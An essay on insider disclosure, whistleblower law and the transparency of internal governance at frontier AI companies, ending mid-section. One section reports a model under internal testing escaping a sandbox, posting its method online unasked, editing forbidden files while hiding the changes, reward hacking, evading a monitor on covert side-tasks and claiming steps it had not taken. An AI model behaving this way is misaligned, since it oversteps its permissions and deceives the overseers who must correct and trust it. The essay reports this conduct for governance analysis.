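# Insider disclosure and the transparency of internal governance at frontier AI companies

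## Frontier AI companies, their internal governance and their insiders

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Their products are based on foundation models, which take huge amounts of data and computing power to build and can do many different jobs, from writing software to analysing a scientific paper. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses "frontier models" for the most capable foundation models.

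Few organisations can afford to build frontier AI models, so a fairly small number of people decide how to train them, what dangers to test for, when staff may start using a new one and whether to sell it. Internal governance means the people, committees, rules and records by which a company makes those decisions. Companies do not have to publish much about it, so outsiders see little of it. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the nonprofit-law scholar Ellen Aprill as saying that "it's really hard to know how well a company is governed".

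Some of the missing information gets out through insider disclosure, in which someone who works for or with a company gives safety-relevant information to someone who would not otherwise have it. Mills (2026) reports a recent case in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, a news story that draws on more than two dozen sources. Readers cannot easily judge whether the employees are right, since nobody outside the companies has used the models in question.

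### Who decides

Shareholders normally choose a company's board of directors, but Anthropic and OpenAI have both departed from this. Both are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public mission as well as the shareholders' interests. Stokel-Walker explains that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has seats for five trustees with no financial stake, appoints and removes four of the company's seven directors. The founders control the vote on the other three. At OpenAI, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation holds 26% of the business and can appoint or remove every director.

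A board may assign safety oversight to a committee. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to its nonprofit foundation, and under an October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general it can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. OpenAI's restructuring also requires the company to consider only its mission when making safety and security decisions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI. These powers are strong on paper, but many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board (the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, does not), and the committee can do little about a problem it hears of too late.

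Safety teams sit below the board, where they test models and build safeguards. Their place in the company can change quickly. OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor.

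The teams' tests depend largely on the developer's safety framework, a published document in which the developer lists the dangerous capabilities it looks for and says what it will do if it finds them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for instance, a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them while it is still in development.

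At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends whether to release a model, and the chief executive or his designee accepts or rejects the recommendation. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the safety framework, make the final decisions on the company's risk assessment and any deployment that follows from it. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards, and need their approval in advance only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose much of the same risk.

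At both companies, the person who runs the business also makes the safety decision, and the bodies meant to check that person depend on what management and staff tell them. Anthropic partly addressed this in an April 2026 revision of its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which entitles the trust to regular briefings and lets it request an outside review.

### One model's path to release

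The case of Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic built in early 2026, illustrates who learns what and when. Most of the detail comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities and safety tests. This one is more than 200 pages long and unusually frank, but it is still the company's account of itself.

**Training.** Staff who watched the training run saw early signs of very strong general abilities and some reward hacking, where a model games the scoring of a task without doing the task properly. People outside the company could not see this stage. OpenAI has since conceded how much safety evidence arises during training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued for requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error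 phase of training.

Anthropic had usually let staff use a new model as soon as the checks made during training looked good. For this model, it added a 24-hour wait. A small team drawn from alignment (the study of whether a model does what its developers intend), interpretability (the study of its inner workings) and security ran about a dozen quick assessments. For example, they replayed a week of real coding requests from inside the company and tried to get the model to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which it refused to do. They found no sign of coherent hidden goals, but the model was better than its predecessor at finishing covert side-tasks without a monitor noticing, and it sometimes invented steps it had not carried out. Research leaders read a single recommendation and lifted the block. The public did not yet know that the model existed when the testers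 and these leaders learned the findings.

On 24 February Anthropic opened an early version of the model to its staff. This was an internal deployment, meaning a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before any public release. The worst behaviour came to light during this use, and Anthropic counted "a few dozen significant incidents". In one, a researcher's test told the model to try to break out of a sealed-off computer and send a message. It succeeded, and the researcher found out from an unexpected email. The model then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. In another incident, it edited files it had no permission to change and made sure the edits would not show in the change history.

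Anthropic admitted that it had not known the level of risk when it first gave staff the model, and that the 24-hour review had missed the most worrying behaviour. It also said that nearly all the incidents involved earlier versions, and that it was fairly confident the model was pursuing its assigned tasks by bad means rather than a separate aim of its own. Clear cover-ups appeared in fewer than one in a million of the coding sessions that its monitoring software examined. At that rate, an outside tester with a few thousand sessions would probably never see one, so only those with access to the company's logs would know about them.

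The public first learned of Claude Mythos through a mistake by Anthropic. On 26 March, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that the company had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in an openly searchable store. One was a draft announcement of the model that warned of unprecedented cybersecurity risks. Anthropic then confirmed that it was testing the model with "early access customers". These customers knew about the model before the public did, as did some outside testers, including government organisations, which received it for evaluation before Anthropic finished its risk assessment.

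On 7 April, 42 days after internal use began, Anthropic published the system card along with the account of the incidents. It offered the model only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. General subscribers got a successor in June, which Anthropic (2026) described as one new model in two configurations. *Behold Mythos!* reported that the company kept Claude Mythos 5 for selected partners at first and sold Claude Fable 5, with extra safeguards, to everyone else.

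OpenAI divides the process in much the same way. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, has successive headings on containment during research, close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against misuse once customers have the model.

Researchers worry most about the gap in oversight of systems that companies deploy internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raised the possibility that companies will keep their most advanced systems permanently internal, for strategic and economic reasons, and found that no governance of internal deployment existed at the time. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) still described outside oversight as limited. It calls for developers to disclose what an internal model can do, how staff use it, what safeguards surround it and who governs it.

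### The insiders

An insider is anyone with non-public knowledge of a developer through work for or with it. That takes in people in very different positions.

Employees see the most, but their access varies. Anthropic may withhold parts of its risk reports even from staff with ordinary clearance, while a large number of employees receive the unredacted text. The company counts on that second group to object if the public version leaves out something important. Likewise, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, lists escalation by employees among the ways the company detects safety incidents. Employees who speak up could lose their salary and perhaps their career, and not only through dismissal. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) quotes an AI worker who said in an anonymous survey that using official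 channels would probably bring "subtle, indirect consequences".

Former employees can no longer be fired, but their knowledge quickly goes out of date because a model can go from first internal use to release in six weeks. They may also still hold vested equity (company shares or similar rights they have already earned), and threats to that equity can keep them silent long after they leave.

Contractors usually see only a small part of a company's work. Anthropic hires crowd workers through outside platforms to compare a model's answers and to try to provoke bad ones. Such a worker may notice a disturbing output without knowing what the company did about it. A contractor can also just stop being offered work. Most existing whistleblower laws cover employees, and Bommasani and colleagues leave open whether to extend protection to contractors, since doing so would increase accountability but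 also require developers to pay for new reporting channels. Wilson and colleagues would extend protection to subcontractors, unpaid advisers and interns.

Directors have power that nobody else on this list has, but they mostly see what executives choose to show them. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety, so the affair is poor evidence of how boards would handle a dangerous model. It is better evidence that directors risk their seats when they act on a suspicion that management is withholding information.

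Third-party evaluators are outside organisations, such as the research group METR, that a developer allows to test its models or safeguards. They see a chosen part of the company for a limited time. Reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about the company's conduct, though they risk not being invited back. Anthropic acknowledges this risk in its rules for choosing reviewers, which exclude teams whose income and reputation depend entirely on continued work with Anthropic and similar companies.

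### Disclosure and its audiences

Not every insider disclosure is whistleblowing. Whistleblowing is the disclosure of wrongdoing or danger to a person or body able to act on it. An engineer who tells a friend at another company that a safety test went badly has made an insider disclosure and little more. If the same engineer writes to a regulator about the test, that is whistleblowing. (The Mythos leak was neither, since nobody meant to pass anything on.)

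A disclosure is protected when the law forbids the employer from retaliating against the person who made it. Retaliation means dismissal, demotion, loss of pay or any other harm imposed because of the disclosure. Bommasani and colleagues found that protection normally requires the matter to be of a kind the law covers and the person to follow the established reporting procedure. The whistleblower typically needs only reasonable cause to believe the allegation, according to Wilson and colleagues, even if it turns out to be wrong.

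The possible recipients of an insider's disclosure differ in their distance from the company. The nearest is the company itself, through a manager, a compliance officer or the board. It can fix a problem fastest, and confidential information stays inside, but the person who hears the complaint may have made the decision in question. Public authorities come next. They may be able to investigate or compel, provided they can understand what they receive and keep it secure. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists technical competence and information security among the qualities a government recipient needs, and describes them as capacities that governments still have to build.

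The last audience is anyone who is neither the company nor a relevant authority, so a private conversation with an outside safety researcher belongs in the same category as a front-page story. Journalists and the public can embarrass a company but cannot order it to do anything, and a careless public disclosure can help competitors or attackers. Another worker in the survey thought that telling journalists anonymously might be the most effective way to raise something urgent, but would prefer a more structured channel if one existed.

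### When the danger is legal

Whistleblower law developed largely to cover reports of lawbreaking, such as fraud or a breach of aviation rules, and it fits AI badly. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a company could release a model without following the procedure in its own safety policy and break no law. Current and former employees made the same complaint in a 2024 open letter, writing that many of the risks they were concerned about were "not yet regulated".

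This is understandable. Much law covers harm that has happened or conduct that a legislature has already thought to forbid, whereas people often worry about what a frontier model might do in a setting nobody has tried. Companies also devise many of the precautions themselves, as Anthropic did with its 24-hour review of Mythos Preview. An employee who thought in February that a day was too short would have been right about the result but would have struggled to name a rule that the company was breaking. Anthropic later chose to hold the model back from general sale. It stated that its safety framework did not require this, so selling the model generally would not have breached the framework either.

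Without a law on the danger itself, insiders have had to rely on laws written for other purposes. Wilson and colleagues describe a complaint based on securities law that OpenAI employees filed in July 2024. Part of the reasoning was that a company that breaks its public safety promises misleads its investors. The argument is ingenious, but it works only if the company has made such promises. If it had made none, it would not have misled investors, and securities law would not protect employees who reported an equally dangerous model.

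Legislators have since made some of these matters a legal duty, notably in California's SB 53. But such laws address very large risks. OpenAI's framework for complying with them refers to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model that escapes from a test computer and posts its method online has not caused harm on that scale, but an engineer may still see the escape as an early warning of something that could. Whether the law protects an engineer who reports it depends on whether it covers only reports of broken rules or also reports of well-founded fears.

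## What companies disclose about their internal governance

A company is transparent about its internal governance when outsiders can find out who makes its safety decisions, what rules and evidence those decisions are based on, and whether the company followed the rules. Transparency about models is separate and covers what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards work.

A single document often contains disclosures about both the model and the company's governance. Anthropic disclosed information about the model when it published test results for Claude Mythos Preview, and about its governance when it admitted that the 24-hour review had fallen short. A company can easily disclose one without the other. For example, it could publish hundreds of pages of test results without mentioning that its safety team had advised against the release.

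Companies can easily publish rules and job titles. Outsiders have a much harder time learning whether a company followed a rule on a particular day, because the evidence is in minutes, emails and logs, or in the memory of someone who was present.

### Safety frameworks

The safety framework is the closest thing most developers have to a published rulebook. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. On each criterion, a framework got 0% for no mention, 50% for decent coverage with important gaps, and 100% for exemplary coverage. Firm promises scored higher than statements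 that the company "may" do something. One researcher scored the governance criteria, another scored the rest, and two more checked all the results for consistency.

The overall scores ran from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. They are low partly because the standard was deliberately set at a level that older industries took decades to reach. That explanation is weaker for governance, where the median was only 20% but a company that matched the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 75%, far higher than under any other heading. Banks and airlines worked out long ago how to set up a risk committee or an internal audit, but most AI companies had not written these into their frameworks.

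The frameworks did best on release decisions, where ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead. They did badly on oversight of the decision-maker. Eight companies scored zero for having an executive risk officer, and seven for internal audit. All twelve scored zero for promising to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference, though Anthropic has since given the reviewers of its risk reports much of that freedom.

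One of the governance criteria, speak-up culture, measures what a framework promises to staff who want to report a problem. The scores on it look quite different from the rest:

| Company | Overall | Governance | Speak-up culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 90% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 25% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 90% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 75% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 75% |

Most of the companies not shown here scored 10% or less on speak-up culture. Anthropic's framework let staff report breaches anonymously, promised to protect them from retaliation, and provided a route to the board for complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements in a way that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. OpenAI lost marks because its framework mentioned a whistleblower policy but did not commit the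 company to non-retaliation.

The scores do not count OpenAI's separate published policy on raising concerns, because the researchers read only the frameworks. SaferAI, which did the scoring, helped G42, an Abu Dhabi company, write its framework. SaferAI disclosed this, but G42's second place on governance is still less reliable than it looks. Anthropic's scores are for its May 2025 policy, which it has since rewritten.

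A bigger problem is that the scores measure what companies promise rather than what they do. xAI's framework committed it to sharing evaluation results, but the company then released Grok 4 without a model card (a shorter document similar to a system card). Conversely, a company with good practices but a framework that gives little detail would score badly. Stelling and colleagues accept both points and conclude that outsiders cannot tell these cases apart without independent audits.

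Companies can also change their promises. Google DeepMind's framework used to name three internal councils that reviewed its safety decisions, but a later version replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". The first version of xAI's framework described what the company "would" do, while the second mostly describes what it "may" do. Neither company gave a clear justification. Their internal practices may not have changed, but readers of Google DeepMind's framework can no longer tell which bodies to ask about. In February 2026, by contrast, Anthropic published its reasons at length when it dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally.

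### System cards and the duties in SB 53

A system card is the company's account of how it applied its framework. The company chooses what to include and usually publishes the card at release, after it has decided to release the model. Cards normally include the conclusion that the risk was acceptable and the tests that support it, but they seldom mention whether anyone senior disagreed.

California's SB 53 has made some of this disclosure compulsory since January 2026. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and how internal governance ensures that staff carry out these processes. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version with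 a justification within 30 days, so a company covered by the law can no longer lawfully make the kind of silent revision that Google DeepMind and xAI made in 2025. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and state how far third-party evaluators took part.

A company that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows exactly what counts as a violation. The law also gives companies an incentive to keep their commitments vague, because it puts the most pressure on those that have committed to the most. A company that has promised to pause at a certain threshold can break that promise, but it is hard to break a statement that the company "may consider" a pause.

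Other reports under SB 53 go to the state, and the public does not see them. A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Large developers also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The law exempts these documents from public records requests. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymised and aggregated annual report on incidents, so readers will not learn which company had which incident.

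The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow, and mostly covers events that have already killed or injured someone. One part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer is the first to judge whether an episode like Mythos Preview's hidden file edits was dangerous enough to report. An employee who disagrees may be the only other person who knows about the episode, which is one reason the law has separate whistleblower rules.

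### What a report on internal use could contain

SB 53 requires summaries of the risk from internal use but does not specify what information about that use they should include. Charnock and colleagues try to fill the gap with specific questions under each of their four headings.

- **Capabilities:** how the internal models differ from those on sale, how they score on tests of AI research ability, and what share of the company's internal computing they take up.
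- **Usage:** which tasks the models do, how long they work without a person steering them, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
- **Safety mitigations:** which safeguards are in place, and whether the company has seriously tried to defeat them.
- **Governance:** who has access, which uses the company prohibits, how staff report incidents, and what the company plans to do if it sees worrying behaviour.

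The list would include models that staff use for sensitive work, even if customers can buy them too, because a model may have far more access inside the company than outside it. The developer would publish a high-level version and give the details in confidence to regulators and trusted evaluators such as METR. It would report every 90 days, or sooner if its use of internal models changed significantly. These reports would improve on system cards, which tend to leave out work that did not contribute to a particular release.

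The researchers grant that companies have good reasons to withhold some information. Figures on computing could reveal a developer's strategy, and rivals who saw a sudden shift towards automated research might speed up their own. Details of safeguards could help attackers, or a misaligned model, to evade them. The researchers think summaries and confidential channels can address most of these risks, which seems right for trade secrets and security. It is less convincing for findings that would embarrass a company. A company that expects to publish whatever it finds has a reason not to investigate thoroughly. Keeping the public version vague only partly removes that reason, because a regulator may also dislike the findings. Companies might also use rivals' disclosures to argue that their own weak practices are normal.

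Charnock and colleagues admit that outsiders without access to the models cannot easily check whether the reports would be true, but they think developers have little incentive to mislead, since false statements in a written record could later be exposed. That works only if someone can eventually compare the record with what happened. Outside evaluators sometimes can. METR has assessed the risk from internal deployment at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI with access to each company's most capable internal models. The outside auditors that six companies have promised the White House may also be able to make the comparison. In other cases, it depends on employees.

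### Stock-market filings

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, called an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Investors can sue over a material falsehood or omission in it, so companies write it much more carefully than they write blog posts about their values. Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October 2026 and announced the close of the share sale on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026).

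Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) discloses in detail who can outvote whom. The seven founders jointly own a special share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters, which lets them keep control of the board seats that the Long-Term Benefit Trust does not fill. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that if most of the founders cannot agree, their share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares, and that it disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in the group for 90 days. According to the filing, ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

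Outsiders had known much less before. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, gave the trust's schedule for appointing directors and noted its right to advance notice of certain major board actions. But the agreement that governs the trust was still not public on 7 October 2026, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong. The post's writer could only presume that the agreement gave shareholders some way to dissolve the trust.

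The S-1 also makes the trust look weaker than its power over the board might suggest. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from a close reading that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic says in the filing that the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. Their influence comes mainly from choosing directors and giving advice.

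The contracts attached to a filing can matter as much as the chapter on governance. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's 33 exhibits, Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Those terms could affect how freely Anthropic can delay a profitable model, and readers would not find them in a safety framework.

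Still, a prospectus is meant to tell investors who controls the company and what might cost them money. Securities law does not require it to include the minutes of a meeting about releasing a model. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic discussed the danger to humanity only briefly and tried to sound like a normal company. The S-1 thus gives a much better picture of who holds power at Anthropic than of how they have used it.

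### Court records

Lawsuits can produce the emails and testimony that the other sources lack, because a court can order a company to hand over internal documents and make its executives answer questions under oath. Elon Musk's case against OpenAI has been the richest source of this kind so far. Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and put in $38 million. In 2024 he sued the company, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, accusing them of turning a charity into a for-profit business behind his back.

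Elon Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI. After a trial in Oakland, California, a nine-person advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict on 18 May 2026 (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The case therefore ended without a ruling on whether OpenAI's leaders had broken promises to him (Daily Sabah, *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*). As a result, the records contain sworn evidence but no finding about which side's account was right.

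They are also lopsided, because each party picked the documents that suited it. Musk's lawyers looked for evidence about donations and profit, and safety came up where it helped one side or the other. Even so, the case brought out material about OpenAI's leadership that the company had never volunteered, including pages from Brockman's private journal and new evidence about the attempt to remove Altman.

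### OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023

OpenAI's board accused Altman of a lack of candour when it dismissed him, but gave the public no example. The next day the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that the decision was not a response to malfeasance or to anything in the company's financial, business, safety or security practices, and called it a breakdown in communication. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave and complaining that the board had produced no evidence for its allegations. They had to choose a side without knowing what the directors knew, although they were better placed to find out than any outsider.

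The directors' reasons for removing Altman became public slowly. In May 2024 Helen Toner, a director who had voted to remove him, said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told the board he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, and that he had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

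The journalist Keach Hagey added detail on the last of these in her book *The Optimist* (2025). OpenAI and its partner Microsoft had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve releases. By Hagey's account, Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but when Toner asked for the paperwork, she found approval for only one. Around the same time, Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. Nobody mentioned the test during a six-hour meeting of the directors, and one of them heard about it from an employee in the hallway on the way out.

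The test in India broke a rule, and the board, which had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, found out by luck. The public would not have learned of the breach from a framework or system card, since even the board had not known about it.

In October 2025, Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist and a director in 2023, testified in Musk's lawsuit that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors before Altman's dismissal. In it, he accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing message because he feared a leak. Most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. The board was therefore acting on complaints from the top of the company, which its public statement had not indicated. But Sutskever conceded that he had not checked some of the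 claims with the people they concerned, so the memo is stronger evidence of what the directors had read than of Altman's conduct.

Altman said he significantly disagreed with Toner's recollection. He said the board had discussed plans for releasing models, and that the model behind ChatGPT had been available for months before the company released ChatGPT as what it expected to be a minor research preview. OpenAI said Altman's ownership of the fund was temporary and that he did not profit from it. He gave it up in 2024. Two later directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, wrote in *The Economist* that they rejected the former directors' claims and had found Altman highly forthcoming.

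The company also relies on the independent review it commissioned from the law firm WilmerHale. The lawyers examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. They concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. They also faulted the directors for acting hastily, without a full inquiry and without giving him a chance to respond. That criticism seems fair, even if the directors reasonably feared that he would outmanoeuvre them.

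OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders cannot see how the lawyers dealt with the start-up fund or the test in India. Sutskever's testimony became public in November 2025, almost two years after the dismissal, because a wealthy co-founder had sued the company.

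## The argument for relying on insiders

A lawsuit between former partners is a slow and unreliable way to learn how a company handles danger. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, favour a more direct one, which is to protect the employees who know about a danger so that they can tell someone able to act on it. Their argument, filled out with points that other people have made, has five premises:

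1. Warning signs of a dangerous model or a reckless decision appear inside the company first.
2. The company has reasons not to share them.
3. Audits and reporting duties miss some of them.
4. Insiders can recognise the signs, and the people they tell will believe them.
5. The gains from insider disclosure exceed the costs.

If all five premises are true, governments and companies should treat insiders as a regular source of information about frontier AI and make it safe for them to speak. The premises do not have to hold in every case. But the argument would fail if, for example, auditors reliably found everything that employees find, or if disclosures helped attackers more than they helped anyone else.

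### Warning signs appear inside the company first

Bullock and Arnold think the people who helped create a model will often be the only ones with the information and expertise to identify its risks. Anthropic's staff, for example, were the first to see Claude Mythos Preview's worst behaviour.

Bommasani and colleagues give a reason for doubt, observing that citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to identify a technology's harms, and that developers alone do not understand foundation models well enough to find all the risks. Thousands of outsiders are willing to test models, far more than any company employs to do so, and they come from more varied backgrounds. A nurse who asks a chatbot about drug doses may well spot a dangerous answer before the developer does.

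This is a good objection for released products, but outsiders cannot test a model they cannot use. During training and internal deployment, only staff and the few outsiders the company lets in can notice anything. The premise also holds for the company's decisions, which stay hidden from users even after release.

A more serious difficulty is that insiders may not see the signs either. The specialists who carried out Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview had full access to the model, but they missed its most worrying behaviour. A whistleblower cannot report a danger that nobody at the company has noticed.

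### Companies have reasons not to share them

Publishing a bad test result can delay a launch, frighten customers and give lawyers evidence to use against the company. Bommasani and colleagues describe two industries in which companies acted on such motives for decades. Tobacco companies confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful, but paid for public statements that stressed the uncertainty. Scientists at ExxonMobil modelled the course of global warming with 63–83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Under a 1998 settlement with American states, the tobacco companies owed an estimated $200–240 billion over the first 25 years.

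AI developers do not look much like tobacco companies. Anthropic voluntarily published an embarrassing account of how Mythos Preview misbehaved, and it is hard to imagine a cigarette maker doing the same. Companies can also benefit from openness. Bommasani and colleagues argue that companies with sound safety practices would face fewer lawsuits if they published them and let others verify them.

However, that incentive works best for companies with good news. A company with poor practices would make itself easier to sue by describing them, so the developers whose findings matter most to outsiders have the strongest reason to keep quiet. A company also risks much less by warning about AI in general than by reporting a specific finding the week before a launch. Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose routine tests show that its new model can plan devastating cyberattacks once its safeguards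 are bypassed, which takes little effort. Under ordinary commercial pressure from rivals that have just released strong models of their own, the company adds safeguards that its employees consider flimsy and misdescribes the results in public.

Authorities may need insiders even when a company has a good reason for secrecy. A developer that finds a security flaw is right not to disclose it publicly before fixing it. But if months pass without a fix, an employee may be the only person who can report the delay to an authority.

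### Audits and reporting duties miss some of them

In 2025, Bullock and Arnold could point out that the United States required hardly any AI audits or reports. That part of their case is now out of date, because SB 53 requires some reports and six companies have promised to hire outside auditors. An optimist could argue that insiders are useful only until these arrangements work properly.

Corporate fraud is a good place to test this, since auditors and a regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), have had legal duties there for decades. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010) starts with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed in the United States between 1996 and 2004. It keeps domestic companies with at least $750 million in assets and drops suits that judges dismissed or that settled for less than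 $3 million. Further screening leaves 216 cases, including Enron and WorldCom. These are alleged frauds, because companies almost always settle without admitting anything.

For each case the economists read about 800 news articles to work out who had first brought the matter to light. At least two people classified each case independently, and the authors classified them all again a year later. In 64 cases the company's own management or board had revealed the problem. Other people exposed the remaining 152:

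| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share of the 152 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% |
| Short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) | 22 | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13.2% |
| Media | 20 | 13.2% |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% |
| SEC | 10 | 6.6% |
| Clients, competitors, shareholders and law firms | 17 | 11.2% |

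Employees exposed more frauds than any other group, but their share is modest, falling to 12% when all 216 cases are counted. Campaigners sometimes use much larger numbers. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, state that whistleblower protections uncover 40% of fraud in other industries, citing a 2018 law review article. Dyck and colleagues found a share that high among healthcare companies, but a much lower share overall.

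Auditors had access to the books and a duty to examine them, yet they were the first to expose only about a tenth of these frauds. This may be partly because they risk losing the client. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client around the same time, compared with 15% of auditors at companies where another outsider exposed the fraud. Third-party evaluators of AI models face a similar risk when they publish unwelcome findings, because the developer decides whether to invite them back.

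Reform can make auditors more effective. After Congress and the accounting profession tightened the rules in 2002, the auditors' share of the frauds that outsiders exposed rose from 6% to 24%. The employees' share fell from 18% to 13%, which could suggest that better audits were starting to replace them, but the 13% represents only five cases. When the frauds are weighted by the fines and settlements that followed, the employees' share rose from 15% to 24%. Even after the reforms, someone other than an auditor was the first to expose three-quarters of the frauds. Optimists are therefore justified in expecting a lot from AI auditors, but not in assuming that they will make employees unnecessary.

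The study includes only frauds that eventually came out, so it cannot show how many went undetected. It also credits whoever started the exposure, so Enron counts as a success for a regional edition of *The Wall Street Journal* rather than for Sherron Watkins, the employee known as its whistleblower. If an employee secretly tipped off a journalist and the article mentioned no source, the study credited the media, so the real contribution of employees is probably larger than 17%.

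### How far fraud resembles AI risk

Employees come across evidence of fraud in their normal work, whereas outsiders have to look for it. Employees of AI companies have the same advantage over outsiders, and it is probably larger. Short sellers and analysts exposed 28% of the frauds, largely by studying public financial reports and industry trends. There is no comparable public information about a model that only staff can use, so two of the groups in the table that exposed the most frauds have no close counterpart in AI.

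Other differences weaken the comparison. Fraud breaks a known rule, and the people who commit it generally know what they are doing, whereas competent people can disagree about whether a frontier model's test result matters. A fraud case also usually ends in a settlement or bankruptcy that gives some idea of who was right, but a warning about a model may never have such an outcome, because the company may change the model or the danger may need conditions that never arise.

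Timing also matters, because investors can recover some of their money from a fraud exposed after three years, but nobody can recall a model's weights once they are on the internet. A study that counts exposures does not show how many of them came early enough to prevent harm.

Cases about physical safety are closer to the situation at frontier AI companies. George Galatis, an engineer at Northeast Utilities who is in Dyck and colleagues' sample, ran into misconduct by management while trying to maintain safety standards. He appeared on the cover of *Time*, and his co-workers shunned him. Transparency International's *Blowing the whistle for corporate success* describes Courtland Kelley, a quality inspector at General Motors who reported safety concerns to his managers. The company sidelined him, and other inspectors became afraid to speak. In 2014 General Motors came under investigation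 for a defect that employees had known about and that investigators linked to 124 deaths. But these cases involved familiar kinds of machines, and engineers knew roughly what failure would look like.

### Insiders can recognise danger and be believed

An insider can be wrong. An engineer who sees one alarming test result may not know that a colleague has already dealt with the cause. Many people who work on AI safety have strong beliefs about where the technology is heading, and someone who expects catastrophe may find signs of it in an ambiguous result. Other insiders may have a grudge against a manager.

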